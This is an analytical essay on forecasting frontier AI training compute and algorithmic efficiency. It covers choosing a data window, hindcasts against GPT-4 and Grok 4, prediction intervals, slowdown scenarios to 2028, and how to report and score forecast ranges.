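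Byrnes says he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model. His account relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The less-than-tenfold figure leaves out data, which he thinks matters a good deal. He guesses that better data accounts for 8-fold of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, and better learning algorithms for 5-fold. Together these give growth of about 70 per cent a year over seven years, well above 30 per cent.

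Better data is also the most convincing explanation for recent progress. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his review even though training compute grew little, and scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain that. Over the same period, developers spent billions of dollars on expert-written examples, synthetic text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho thinks efficiency growth may have sped up in recent years, though he is unsure how fast it was before post-training became important.

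Algorithmic efficiency has probably grown faster since 2024 if the measure includes post-training and data made for particular skills. There is no comparable evidence for pretraining alone, because the 2024 study covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023. A forecaster who wants a current pretraining rate therefore has to use an average from before reasoning models existed. The newer, faster rates come from about two years of data, which may include a one-time jump.

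## Choosing the data period for a forecast and testing it on the past

A trend fitted to a short period has a noisy slope, but one fitted to a long period may reflect a growth rate that stopped applying years ago. The better choice depends on how much the growth rate has changed, which the forecaster usually doesn't know.

### A kink four years before the forecast

Suppose again that a dataset has eight models a year and a scatter of 0.7 orders of magnitude. It now covers ten years, and the growth rate changed four years before the end, but the level did not jump. The forecaster wants the current slope and can fit either all ten years or only the last four.

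Under the 6u(1 − u) weighting, the old slope gets this share of the weight in the ten-year fit:

3·(0.6)² − 2·(0.6)³ = 0.65

If the slope changed by d orders of magnitude a year, the ten-year estimate is therefore off by 0.65d on average, with a standard error of 0.027. The four-year estimate has no such bias, but its standard error is 0.107. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard error, so the two windows are equally good when

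(0.65d)² + 0.027² = 0.107²

This gives d = 0.16, which is a change in annual growth by a factor of about 1.4, such as from 4.5× to 6.5× or to 3.1×. If growth changed by less than that, the ten-year window has the smaller expected error, even though most of its weight is on the old growth rate.

Comparing forecasts of compute five years ahead instead of slopes gives nearly the same threshold, about 0.15. But a straight line fitted across a change in growth rate also misses the compute of the latest models. If growth had slowed from 6.9× to 4.2× a year at the kink, the ten-year line would end at about twice the compute of the latest models, and five years later it would be ten times too high. Starting the forecast from the typical compute of recent models, with the same slope, would reduce the error to a factor of five.

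The long window has an even greater advantage when the change in growth is very recent. If growth changed only two years before the end of the data, a two-year fit has a standard error of 0.30, and annual growth must have changed by a factor of more than about 2.2 for the short window to do better. A forecaster who knows that growth has changed may therefore still do better by including the older data.

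### Including some of the older data

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that including some data from before a break can reduce the expected forecast error, even when the break date is known. The case for including older data is stronger when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the data became noisier after it.

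The table shows the expected error in the slope for the invented case, in orders of magnitude a year.

| Change in slope | 4-year window | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years | Average of windows from 4 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.22 (6.9× to 4.2×) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
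| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Adding one year of old data to the four-year window helps in every row, even when annual growth changed by a factor of 2.5. The old data does little harm because the ends of a window get little weight. In the five-year window, the old slope gets only about 10 per cent of the weight.

Choosing the best window from such a table requires knowing the date and size of the break, and estimates of both are poor. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated a method that uses the estimated break to calculate how much old data to include. It usually did slightly worse than dropping all data before the estimated date. When a small break came after observation 25 of 100, the estimated date averaged observation 16.

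Cross-validation can work without a break date. The forecaster sets aside the last quarter of the data and, for every possible starting date, forecasts each set-aside observation using the data from that date up to the observation. The forecaster then chooses the starting date that gives the smallest average squared error. In the simulations, this worked well for breaks of moderate size and reduced accuracy by only 2 or 3 per cent when there was no break.

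This procedure is less suited to frontier AI models. A quarter of Epoch AI's 2024 top-ten sample is about two dozen models, many from the same few developers, so the winning date could easily have won by luck. The procedure also favors dates that forecast the next model well, and that model usually appears within a couple of months. Over that short a time, growth of 4× a year and growth of 6× a year lead to almost the same forecast.

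### Averaging over windows and down-weighting old data

Another remedy is to fit the same trend to several windows that all end today and average the forecasts. Pesaran and Pick analysed this in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (2011) for a series whose mean shifts at an unknown date. In one of their examples, the series has 100 observations and its mean shifts by one standard deviation of the noise 20 observations before the end. Averaging the forecasts then reduces the mean squared error by 0.38 times the noise variance, compared with using all the data. If there is no shift, averaging increases the error by less than 0.01 times that variance.

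They also compared averaging with the common practice of estimating the break date and discarding all earlier data. Averaging did better for breaks up to three-quarters the size of the noise, and worse once the break was as large as the noise. When a break is obvious, discarding the data before it is therefore the better choice.

The gains on real data were small. For weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, averaging forecasts from different windows gave a typical error about 3 per cent lower than fitting only to data after the estimated break. Fitting to all past data did about as well, so most of the improvement came from not relying on estimated break dates. In an earlier working paper, Pesaran and Pick forecast monthly inflation in 21 OECD countries and found that averaging generally did better than using a single window.

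In the invented case, averaging performs almost as well as the best single window unless the change is very large. It needs no break date, so it is a sensible default when the evidence for a break is weak.

Down-weighting keeps all the data but gives older models less influence. In a weighted least-squares fit, each squared distance from the line is multiplied by

w = 0.5^(age/H)

where H is the half-life in years. Pesaran and Pick tried weights that shrink by 5 per cent and by 1 per cent with each step back in the data. With eight models a year, these correspond to half-lives of 1.7 and 8.6 years. The faster rate beat window averaging for large breaks and lost for small ones, and the slower rate did the opposite. Choosing a half-life is therefore much the same problem as choosing a window. In the invented case, a half-life of 1.7 years gives nearly the same errors as the averages in the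 table.

Down-weighting makes most sense if growth drifts gradually, because there is no break date to find. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends another method for gradual change. This method first fits a model over a long pilot window, letting the coefficients drift, and then picks the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the pilot's. It reduced errors in simulations, but it is designed for large economic datasets and needs a pilot window much longer than the windows it chooses between, which fifteen years of AI models can hardly provide.

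For frontier training compute, choosing the data period has become easier with time. Growth slowed around 2018, and the compute estimates, which end in 2025, cover more than seven years of the slower growth. At seven models a year, a fit to those years estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.045 orders of magnitude per year. A fit starting in 2010 gives about half its weight to the older, faster growth, which biases the slope by about 0.11. The exact break date hardly matters, because starting a year too early gives the older growth only about 4 per cent of the weight.

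Choosing a data period is harder for algorithmic efficiency than for training compute, because the rates from before and after the possible speed-up of 2024 mostly come from different methods and measures of performance. A forecaster therefore can't simply choose different start and end dates within one dataset.

### How to run a hindcast

Theory can suggest a window, but past forecasts can show how well it would have worked. A hindcast with a moving forecast date goes as follows:

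1. Pick a past date. Keep only the models, compute estimates and inclusion rules available by then.
2. Fit the trend with a window rule fixed in advance, such as "the last six years".
3. Forecast one, two, three and five years ahead.
4. Record each error as log10(forecast/actual), so that forecasts twice too high and twice too low count equally.
5. Move the date forward by six months or a year and repeat.
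6. Average the squared errors for each horizon, and compare window rules with each other and with a simple fit to the whole record.

The first step, recreating the data a forecaster had at the time, is the hardest, and deleting later models from today's database isn't enough. A forecaster in 2018 would have used a much higher compute figure for AlphaGo Zero than Epoch AI gives now. Some small models also enter the database years late, once they have enough citations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds fewer notable models with known compute in recent years, but in a year-old copy of the database the decline started earlier. This suggests that much of the decline comes from late reporting.

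Rules for which models to include can also reflect hindsight, as the exclusion of the two AlphaGo systems did. Epoch AI adopted the top-ten rule in 2024, partly because the models it selected matched the researchers' sense of which ones were at the frontier.

In a simpler hindcast, the same Epoch AI study splits the current data at 2019 or 2022, extends the compute trend, and predicts how many new notable models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024. The two-year forecasts were off by 5 models on average and the five-year forecasts by 8.5. These errors don't directly measure error in the growth rate, because the counts also depend on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among those models.

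### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used 5 × 10^25. The table projects training compute from GPT-3 at five published growth rates, over the 2.8 years to GPT-4 and the 3.5 years to Gemini Ultra.

| Growth per year | Fitted to | Published | Forecast for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Forecast for Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
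|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | large-scale models, 2015 to 2022 | 2022 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3.2× | notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 2024 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4.4× | milestone models, 2010 to 2022 | 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 6.9× | top 10, 2010 to June 2020 | 2024 | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 11.5× | OpenAI's selection, 2012 to 2017 | 2018 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

Of these, the rates of 3.2× and 6.9× come closest to a fair test of what a careful analyst could have forecast in June 2020, because Epoch AI fitted them only to earlier models. The lower rate gives a forecast of GPT-4's training compute that is about 2.6 times too low, and the higher rate gives one about 3.3 times too high. Epoch AI considers these forecasts reasonably consistent with the outcome. But they differ by a factor of more than eight after less than three years, and the analyst would have had no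 clear reason to prefer either.

Extending the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two growth rates gives about 5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for notable models and 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the top ten. GPT-4's training compute falls between these ranges, so the intervals would not have helped to forecast it. They leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend.

OpenAI's 2018 rate overestimates training compute about 14-fold for GPT-4 and more than 30-fold for Gemini Ultra. It is also the only rate in the table published before GPT-3 came out. The two rates from 2022 were published before GPT-4 but use some data from after GPT-3. The 4.4× rate gives almost exactly the right compute for both models, while the 2.3× rate from the same paper underestimates GPT-4's by a factor of more than six.

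Epoch AI also shows that growing GPT-3's training compute by 4× to 5× a year gives roughly the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Both models were in the data behind the 4–5× range, so this is a useful check on the arithmetic but not a test of the forecast.

The compute estimates used to test the forecasts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's "speculative" figure for GPT-4 could be off by a factor of 31. The forecasts based on the 3.2× and 6.9× rates missed that figure by much less than this, so GPT-4 alone can't show which rate was better. It is stronger evidence against the 11.5× rate, particularly as the forecast for Gemini Ultra at that rate missed by even more.

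### Testing the 4–5× range on Grok 4

Grok 4 is a fairer test because it came out in July 2025, more than a year after Epoch AI published the range. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra's training compute gives 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for that month at 4× a year and 6.5 × 10^26 at 5× a year. Grok 4's estimated training compute is between the two, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The success is not strong evidence for the forecast's growth rate, because the period was only 19 months. Over that time, growth of 3.2× a year would have given 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and 6.9× would have given 1.1 × 10^27. Both are within about a factor of two of Grok 4's estimated compute, which could itself be off by that much.

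The result also depends on the month chosen for the test. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. A month earlier, the 4–5× range already implied between 2.3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least twice the record at the time. Because the compute record rises in jumps, a trend looks better when tested just after a jump than just before one. A fair hindcast therefore compares the trend with the record at regular dates, including those when nothing new came out.

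There are few independent tests. If the first four-year window starts in 2010, the first forecast date is 2014. Because the estimates end in mid-2025, there is room for only two five-year tests that don't overlap. With a ten-year window, there is room for one. Moving the forecast date forward six months at a time produces many more errors to average, but most of them share the same models and outcomes. For example, the GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra tests start from the same model and end nine months apart. We can use the record to reject a very bad growth rate, but not to tell whether a six-year window is better than an eight-year one.

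### A capability forecast made just before reasoning models

In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast of capabilities instead of compute. They extended the trend in the most capable models from the start of September 2024 and compared it with actual results over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, which they attribute to reasoning models. They deliberately chose a date that was close to the worst case, and every model that later advanced their capability frontier was a reasoning model.

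The size of the miss depends on which trend line is extended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the researchers' scale in June 2024. Extending their estimated slope for the period before April 2024, 0.35 units a year, from that score gives about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. That gap is more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. The hindcast also relies on some hindsight, because the researchers calculated the earlier scores from benchmark results they collected in 2025.

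A different data period would hardly have helped, because even if growth sped up in April 2024, a forecaster in September 2024 had only five months of faster progress to fit. Pesaran and Timmermann, and Pesaran and Pick, assume that no further break occurs between the forecast date and the date being forecast. That assumption is reasonable for next week's stock returns but much stronger for AI over five years, given the apparent changes of pace in 2018 and 2024.

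### Evidence from other technologies

AI offers few independent tests of trend forecasts, so results from other technologies are useful. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. For every possible starting year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extended that rate from the latest value, up to 20 years ahead.

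They found that trends do break, sometimes clearly, but the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Once they adjusted for each technology's volatility and the length of the forecast, the errors followed roughly one common pattern. Unlike the error from a single fitted line, these errors include the effect of breaks after the forecast date.

Farmer and Lafond also found that starting from the latest value usually gave better forecasts than extending a fitted line, especially over short periods. For AI models, the average level of several recent models is probably a safer starting point, because much of the scatter comes from differences between developers and doesn't carry over to the next model. Farmer and Lafond used a five-year window because it let them make many forecasts from short records, so their hindcasts are not evidence for choosing that length.

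Farmer and Lafond's sample may make trends look steadier than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to drop. However, Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results change little when they remove parts of the data.

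Both AI trends are also usually estimated to be faster than any technology in this sample. The fastest, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year. In general, the faster a technology improved, the more its yearly progress varied. Algorithmic efficiency is the same kind of quantity as a falling unit cost, but training compute also depends on how much developers decide to spend. A steady record for technology costs is therefore weaker evidence that compute will stay on trend than that algorithmic efficiency will.

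## Reporting uncertainty with the point forecast

Once a forecaster has chosen a sample and a window, the fitted line gives one number for any future date. The width of the range around that number depends on which errors the forecaster counts. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a forecasting blog post, lists four sources of error: random scatter, error in the fitted parameters, the choice of model, and changes in the process that generates the data. Data on AI training compute have a fifth, measurement error, because many of the figures are estimates.

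| Source of error | Example | Does a standard bootstrap interval for the slope cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of single models | a developer trains a model far above the trend | only its effect on the slope |
| Slope error | a slightly different set of models gives a different slope | yes |
| Measurement | the figure for GPT-4 is three times too high | random errors yes, drifting or shared errors no |
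| Specification | a top-ten rule gives a different slope from a notability rule | no |
| Future breaks | developers run short of chips in 2027 | no |

A bootstrap can capture a little of the specification error if it makes a modeling choice again in each resample. For trends with a bend, Epoch AI picks the best-fitting break date by BIC and reports how much that date varies across resamples, so its range for the later growth rate includes uncertainty about the date. The range doesn't include uncertainty about whether to model the break as a kink or a jump, or whether to leave out the AlphaGo systems.

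### The fitted line and a single new model

Two formulas cover the scatter and the slope error. Let ŷ be the forecast on the logarithmic scale, t* the forecast date, t̄ the average release date of the n models in the fit, and s their scatter around the line. The range for the line is

ŷ ± c·s·√(1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

and the range for one new model is

ŷ ± c·s·√(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

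The multiplier c sets the confidence level. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* uses 1.96 for an approximate 95 per cent range. For a 90 per cent range with 48 models, c is 1.68.

The invented case has a six-year window, 48 models and a scatter of 0.7 orders of magnitude. A forecast three years past the end of the data is six years from the middle of the window, so (t* − t̄)² is 36. The sum in the denominator is 48 × 6²/12, or 144. The line's standard error is therefore 0.7 × √(0.02 + 0.25), or 0.36 orders of magnitude, and its 90 per cent range is a factor of about 4 either way. For a single new model, the standard error is 0.7 × √1.27, or 0.79, and the range is a factor of 21 either way.

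Both ranges describe a typical model in the sample, so neither applies to the largest training run, which is always at the upper edge of the scatter. A forecast of the largest run should start from recent record-setting runs and take only the slope from the fit.

The formula for a single model also assumes that the scatter around the line is normally distributed. Penn State's course notes, *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, warn that this assumption matters a lot for predicting a new observation but much less for estimating the line when the sample is large. Top-ten samples violate the assumption because the selection rule cuts off the lower side of the scatter. An easy fix is to replace ±1.68s with the actual percentiles of the residuals.

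Gardner proposed measuring the size of the errors at each forecast distance while fitting the model, instead of relying on theory. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, his 95 per cent ranges contained 95.8 per cent of later values. The AI record is too short to do this for forecasts five years ahead, but it could be done for forecasts one year ahead.

### When shocks don't fade

The fitted line assumes that a model's distance from the trend has no bearing on the next model's. If one year's compute comes in high, the forecast for later years hardly moves. A random walk with drift makes the opposite assumption. Each year's growth is the average rate plus a shock, and the shock stays in the level for good. Farmer and Lafond show that the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is then

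σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and more data can't reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from error in the drift. If σ also has to be estimated, the range widens again, because the multiplier comes from a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

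The value of σ for AI compute is unclear. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks, with roughly σ = 0.51·g^0.72, where g is the rate of improvement and both are in natural logarithms. Extending that curve to growth of 4.5× a year gives a σ of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and their straight-line version gives 0.5. Both estimates are extrapolations well beyond the fastest technology in their data. The next table treats σ as known at 0.3 and uses six years of data.

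| Years ahead | Fitted line, 90% range | One new model, 90% range | Random walk, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×/÷ 2.7 | ×/÷ 18 | ×/÷ 3.4 |
| 3 | ×/÷ 4.1 | ×/÷ 21 | ×/÷ 11 |
| 5 | ×/÷ 6.3 | ×/÷ 26 | ×/÷ 31 |
| 10 | ×/÷ 19 | ×/÷ 55 | ×/÷ 350 |

The line and the random walk give similar ranges after one year but very different ones after ten. Even the random walk's range may be too narrow. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, a random walk with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones. They matched the actual errors by letting 63 per cent of each shock carry over into the next year's change. With that carry-over, the three-year range above widens from a factor of 11 to about 20.

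The choice between a fitted line and a random walk depends on what causes the deviations from the trend. A fitted line suits differences between developers, since a startup's small model doesn't make Google's next model smaller. But changes in chip fleets, data centres, budgets and methods carry over into later years. A cluster that opens a year early is still there the year after, and a published discovery remains known. The levels of the frontier and of algorithmic efficiency therefore behave more like random walks.

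Both kinds of noise apply to a single new model, so their variances add. In the invented example, the total variance three years ahead is 0.7² + 0.3² × 4.5, or about 0.90, which gives a range of a factor of 36 either way.

The size of the lasting shocks is hard to estimate from the data. With eight models a year and a scatter of 0.7, scatter alone produces an error of about 0.25 in each yearly average and about 0.35 in the change from one year's average to the next. An analyst who treated those yearly changes as lasting shocks would estimate a σ of 0.35 even if the trend had none.

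### Forecasting the largest run at the end of 2028

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. Growth of 5× a year would multiply that record by about 280 in the three and a half years to the end of 2028, reaching 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP. Growth of 4× to 6× a year gives a range of 6.4 × 10^28 to 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP, with the top about 4 times the bottom.

That range assumes the starting figure for Grok 4's compute is exact. If that figure could be off by a factor of 2, the range widens from a factor of 2.0 either way to a factor of about 2.7.

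The choice of specification matters more. Growth rates in Epoch AI's 2024 study range from 3.3× a year (the kinked fit to frontier models with the AlphaGo systems left in) to about 7× (the fastest growth that Epoch AI considers consistent with the language-model data). Those rates give forecasts of 3.3 × 10^28 and 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP, which differ by a factor of 14. This wider range isn't a 90 per cent interval, because one end is a central estimate and the other an upper limit. A forecaster can do better by listing the defensible fits individually.

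| Sample and fit | Growth per year | 90% interval | Record at the end of 2028 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to 2024, one line | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× | 7 × 10^28 |
| Top 10 after 2018, kink, no AlphaGo | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× | 8 × 10^28 |
| Top 10 after 2018, jump, no AlphaGo | 4.8× | 3.8× to 6.0× | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Top 10 after 2018, kink | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× | 3 × 10^28 |
| Top 10 after 2018, jump | 4.4× | 3.7× to 5.3× | 9 × 10^28 |
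| Top 10 language models after mid-2020, kink | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| Top 10 language models after mid-2020, jump | 6.7× | 3.5× to 9.3× | 4 × 10^29 |

The last row rarely gets quoted, although its BIC is slightly better than that of the kinked fit above it.

A weighted mixture combines the list into one distribution. The forecaster assigns each row a weight, picks a row at random in proportion to the weights, draws a growth rate from that row's interval, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting variance is the average variance within the rows plus the variance between their central estimates. With equal weights and a bell-shaped distribution for each row, the median is about 4.3× a year and the middle 90 per cent runs from 3.1× to 7.8×. A little over half of the variance comes from disagreement between rows, which no single bootstrap would show.

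Choosing equal weights is also a judgment. Dropping the last row lowers the top of the range from 7.8× to 6.0×, so a published mixture should include its weights.

The fits in a mixture of this kind can also all miss in the same direction. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares cost forecasts based on time alone (Moore's law) with forecasts based on cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Seven fits to largely the same AI models are even more likely to miss together, so the spread between them doesn't cover the risk that growth changes after the data end.

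The risk of a break in the trend needs its own probability, and one starting point is how often breaks have happened. The record since 2010 has one clear change of pace in about fifteen years. If breaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of another within three and a half years is about one in five.

The evidence on hardware is a reason to report more uncertainty. Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 35 per cent utilization, would need almost three and a half years to perform 1.4 × 10^29 operations. Even the 3.3 × 10^28 at the low end of the wider range would occupy the whole site for nearly ten months. Developers could combine several sites and use 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI notes is about twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100, but those two changes together would have to provide a large increase in computing power.

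Suppose, then, that growth slows. The record reaches 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027 and grows 2.5× to 4× a year after that, which puts it between 6 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^28 at the end of 2028. Mixing this case with the seven fits gives:

| Probability of the slowdown | 5th percentile (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | 95th percentile (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^29 |
| 20% | 8 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^29 |
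| 40% | 7 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^29 |

Giving the slowdown a 20 per cent probability cuts the bottom of the range by more than two-thirds but barely moves the median. At 60 per cent, the median falls to about 1.3 × 10^28, because most of the distribution belongs to the slow case. The distribution has two peaks with little between them, so a median near the gap describes neither. It is more useful to report a forecast for each case and the probability of the slowdown. Given what is known about chips and sites, 40 per cent seems more reasonable than 20, though it's hard to defend any exact figure.

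### Adding algorithmic efficiency

A forecast of effective compute has to combine the two trends, and their uncertainties differ so much in size that one of them nearly disappears. Take compute growth of 5× a year with a 90 per cent range of 4× to 6×, and efficiency growth of 10× a year with Ho's 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. The ranges have different confidence levels, so they have to become standard deviations before they can be combined:

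- **Compute:** (log10 6 − log10 4)/(2 × 1.645) = 0.054
- **Efficiency:** (log10 50 − log10 2)/(2 × 1.282) = 0.545

If the errors are independent, the variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.0029 + 0.2975), or 0.548. The central estimate is 50× a year, and the 80 per cent range is a factor of 5 either way, or about 10× to 250×. Efficiency accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, so knowing compute growth exactly would hardly change the range. With the mixture's wider compute range of 3.1× to 7.8×, efficiency would still account for about 95 per cent.

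The range widens quickly with time because Ho's uncertainty is about a rate that would apply every year. Over three and a half years, the central estimate is about 900,000-fold growth, with an 80 per cent range of 3,000-fold to 250 million-fold. Treating each year's error as independent would give a range of only about 40,000-fold to 18 million-fold, which is far too narrow if the rate itself is wrong.

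The errors in the compute and efficiency trends aren't independent. Some methods estimate efficiency growth by dividing out compute growth, so the two errors partly cancel in the product. Scale dependence makes the errors compound instead, because some innovations look more valuable in bigger runs. Limited funding has the same effect, since a company that can't afford a larger training run probably can't afford as many experiments either.

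For one year's growth, correlation between the two errors has little effect on the width of the range, because one error is a tenth the size of the other. A correlation of 0.5 changes the range from 10–250× to about 9–270×, and a correlation of −0.5 changes it to about 11–230×.

The link between algorithmic gains and compute growth matters more in scenarios where compute growth changes. Based on the small-scale experiments, halving compute growth to 2.5× a year would lower the gain from the switch to Transformers from 1.9× to 1.4× a year. If Ho's 10× fell in the same proportion, to about 7.4×, effective compute would grow about 18× a year, compared with 25× if the 10× stayed fixed.

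### What published forecasts disclose

Anyone can recompute Epoch AI's bootstrap intervals because the code is public, and the appendices include the fits that Epoch AI decided against. The "4-5x/year" recommended in the summary is a rounded description of several central estimates, but it is easy to misread as an interval. That range is narrower than the 90 per cent interval for frontier growth after 2018, and much narrower than the interval for language models.

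The subjective ranges in Ho's review for Epoch AI and Scher's study for MIRI allow for more kinds of error, but readers can't reproduce them. Ho lists the earlier estimates with their intervals in an appendix, and Scher gives both of his averages, so readers can at least see what each judgment started from.

Such ranges can change a lot in a short time. In May 2025 Epoch AI wrote that existing estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Nine months later, Ho's best guess was about twice the top of that range. Post-training accounts for part of the gap.

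The same Epoch AI report from May 2025, which forecasts how many models will pass given compute thresholds, uses scenarios to handle uncertainty about specification. Epoch AI expects 61 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 in its conservative scenario, 235 in the median one and 528 in the aggressive one. The 80 per cent band around each scenario covers chip efficiency, run length and the distribution of compute among models. It doesn't cover investment, which ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion for the largest cluster in 2030. Epoch AI rightly says so in the caption, but it gives the scenarios no probabilities, so a reader can't turn them into a forecast. It also reports that a check on electricity led it to cut investment in the median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion, a kind of correction that usually goes unmentioned.

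The best example of how to report uncertainty comes from a related trend, the growth in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling time for three starting dates and two sets of tasks, with 95 per cent intervals where available.

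| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 | 3.6× |
| since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17× |

Rows within a column differ only in the window, while the columns differ mainly in the tasks, although the new set also has fewer models. Over two years, the three rates in the last column give growth of 13-fold, 48-fold and about 300-fold, so the choice of starting year matters more than the error in any one row. METR explains that its bootstrap resamples groups of tasks, single tasks and attempts, so the resulting interval shows how much the result depends on the tasks but does not account for a change of trend. The table's main gap is the lack of an interval for the fastest rate, which needs one most.

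The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which used the table, adopted a doubling time of about 3.5 months based on the newest data and put "10x/Year" in its headline. But the post also plots the slower trend, and its author expects progress to return to it in 2026 or 2027.

Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) listed the main sources of error, the size of each and whether the published interval covers it. The choice of tasks, which the interval covers, often changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimate for recent models by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, by 40 per cent, from 12 hours to about 7. Errors in the assumed task lengths might account for another 30 per cent, though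 METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent.

Most of the alternatives fall inside the published interval, but most are also lower than the published estimate, so a fair range would extend further below the estimate than above it. The same post describes a fitting mistake whose correction lowered the estimates for the latest models by up to 20 per cent and those for earlier models by less. An error like that changes the slope of the trend line as well as its level. A similar list for training compute would take a day to write, but nobody seems to have published one.

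### A reporting checklist

1. Name the quantity, the inclusion rule, the window and the date of the last model in the fit.
2. Give the slope with its interval and confidence level, and say what the bootstrap resamples.
3. Give separate ranges for the trend, for a single new model and for the record, if the forecast is about the record.
4. Say how reliable the latest data points are, especially the one the forecast starts from.
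5. Show the forecast under other defensible samples, windows and models, including the ones that look inconvenient.
6. State the probability of a break, and the forecast with and without one.
7. Mark which numbers come from a calculation and which from judgment, and publish any weights.
8. Record the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and name the source that will settle the outcome.

Developers may never publish the compute of the largest training run in 2028, so a forecaster should say in advance whose estimate will count and what happens if no estimate exists.

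### Scoring the ranges later

A range that contains the outcome isn't necessarily a good one, since a range from zero to infinity always does. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) follows the usual principle, which is to make ranges as narrow as possible while they still contain the outcome as often as claimed. The interval score puts both aims into one number. For a range from l to u at confidence level 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

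(u − l) + (2/α)·(the distance by which y falls outside the range)

*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes the interval score as the length of the interval plus a penalty for a miss, so lower scores are better. All the values should be base-10 logarithms, or the score will depend almost entirely on the largest numbers. The penalty is 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval. At 90 per cent confidence α is 0.1, so each order of magnitude outside the interval adds 20 points.

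The table scores three of the 2028 forecasts against possible outcomes, treating each as a 90 per cent range.

| Forecast range | Outcome 10^29 | Outcome 3 × 10^28 | Outcome 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6× a year | 0.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| 3.3–7× a year | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Mixture with a 40% chance of a slowdown | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The narrow range scores better if the trend holds and much worse if it doesn't. The scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the range they actually believe.

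A single range can't show whether the forecaster expected a distribution with two peaks. The weighted interval score, used in *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025), averages the score over several confidence levels and the median, so it rewards accuracy in the middle of the distribution as well as at the ends. The five percentiles in the checklist are enough to compute it.

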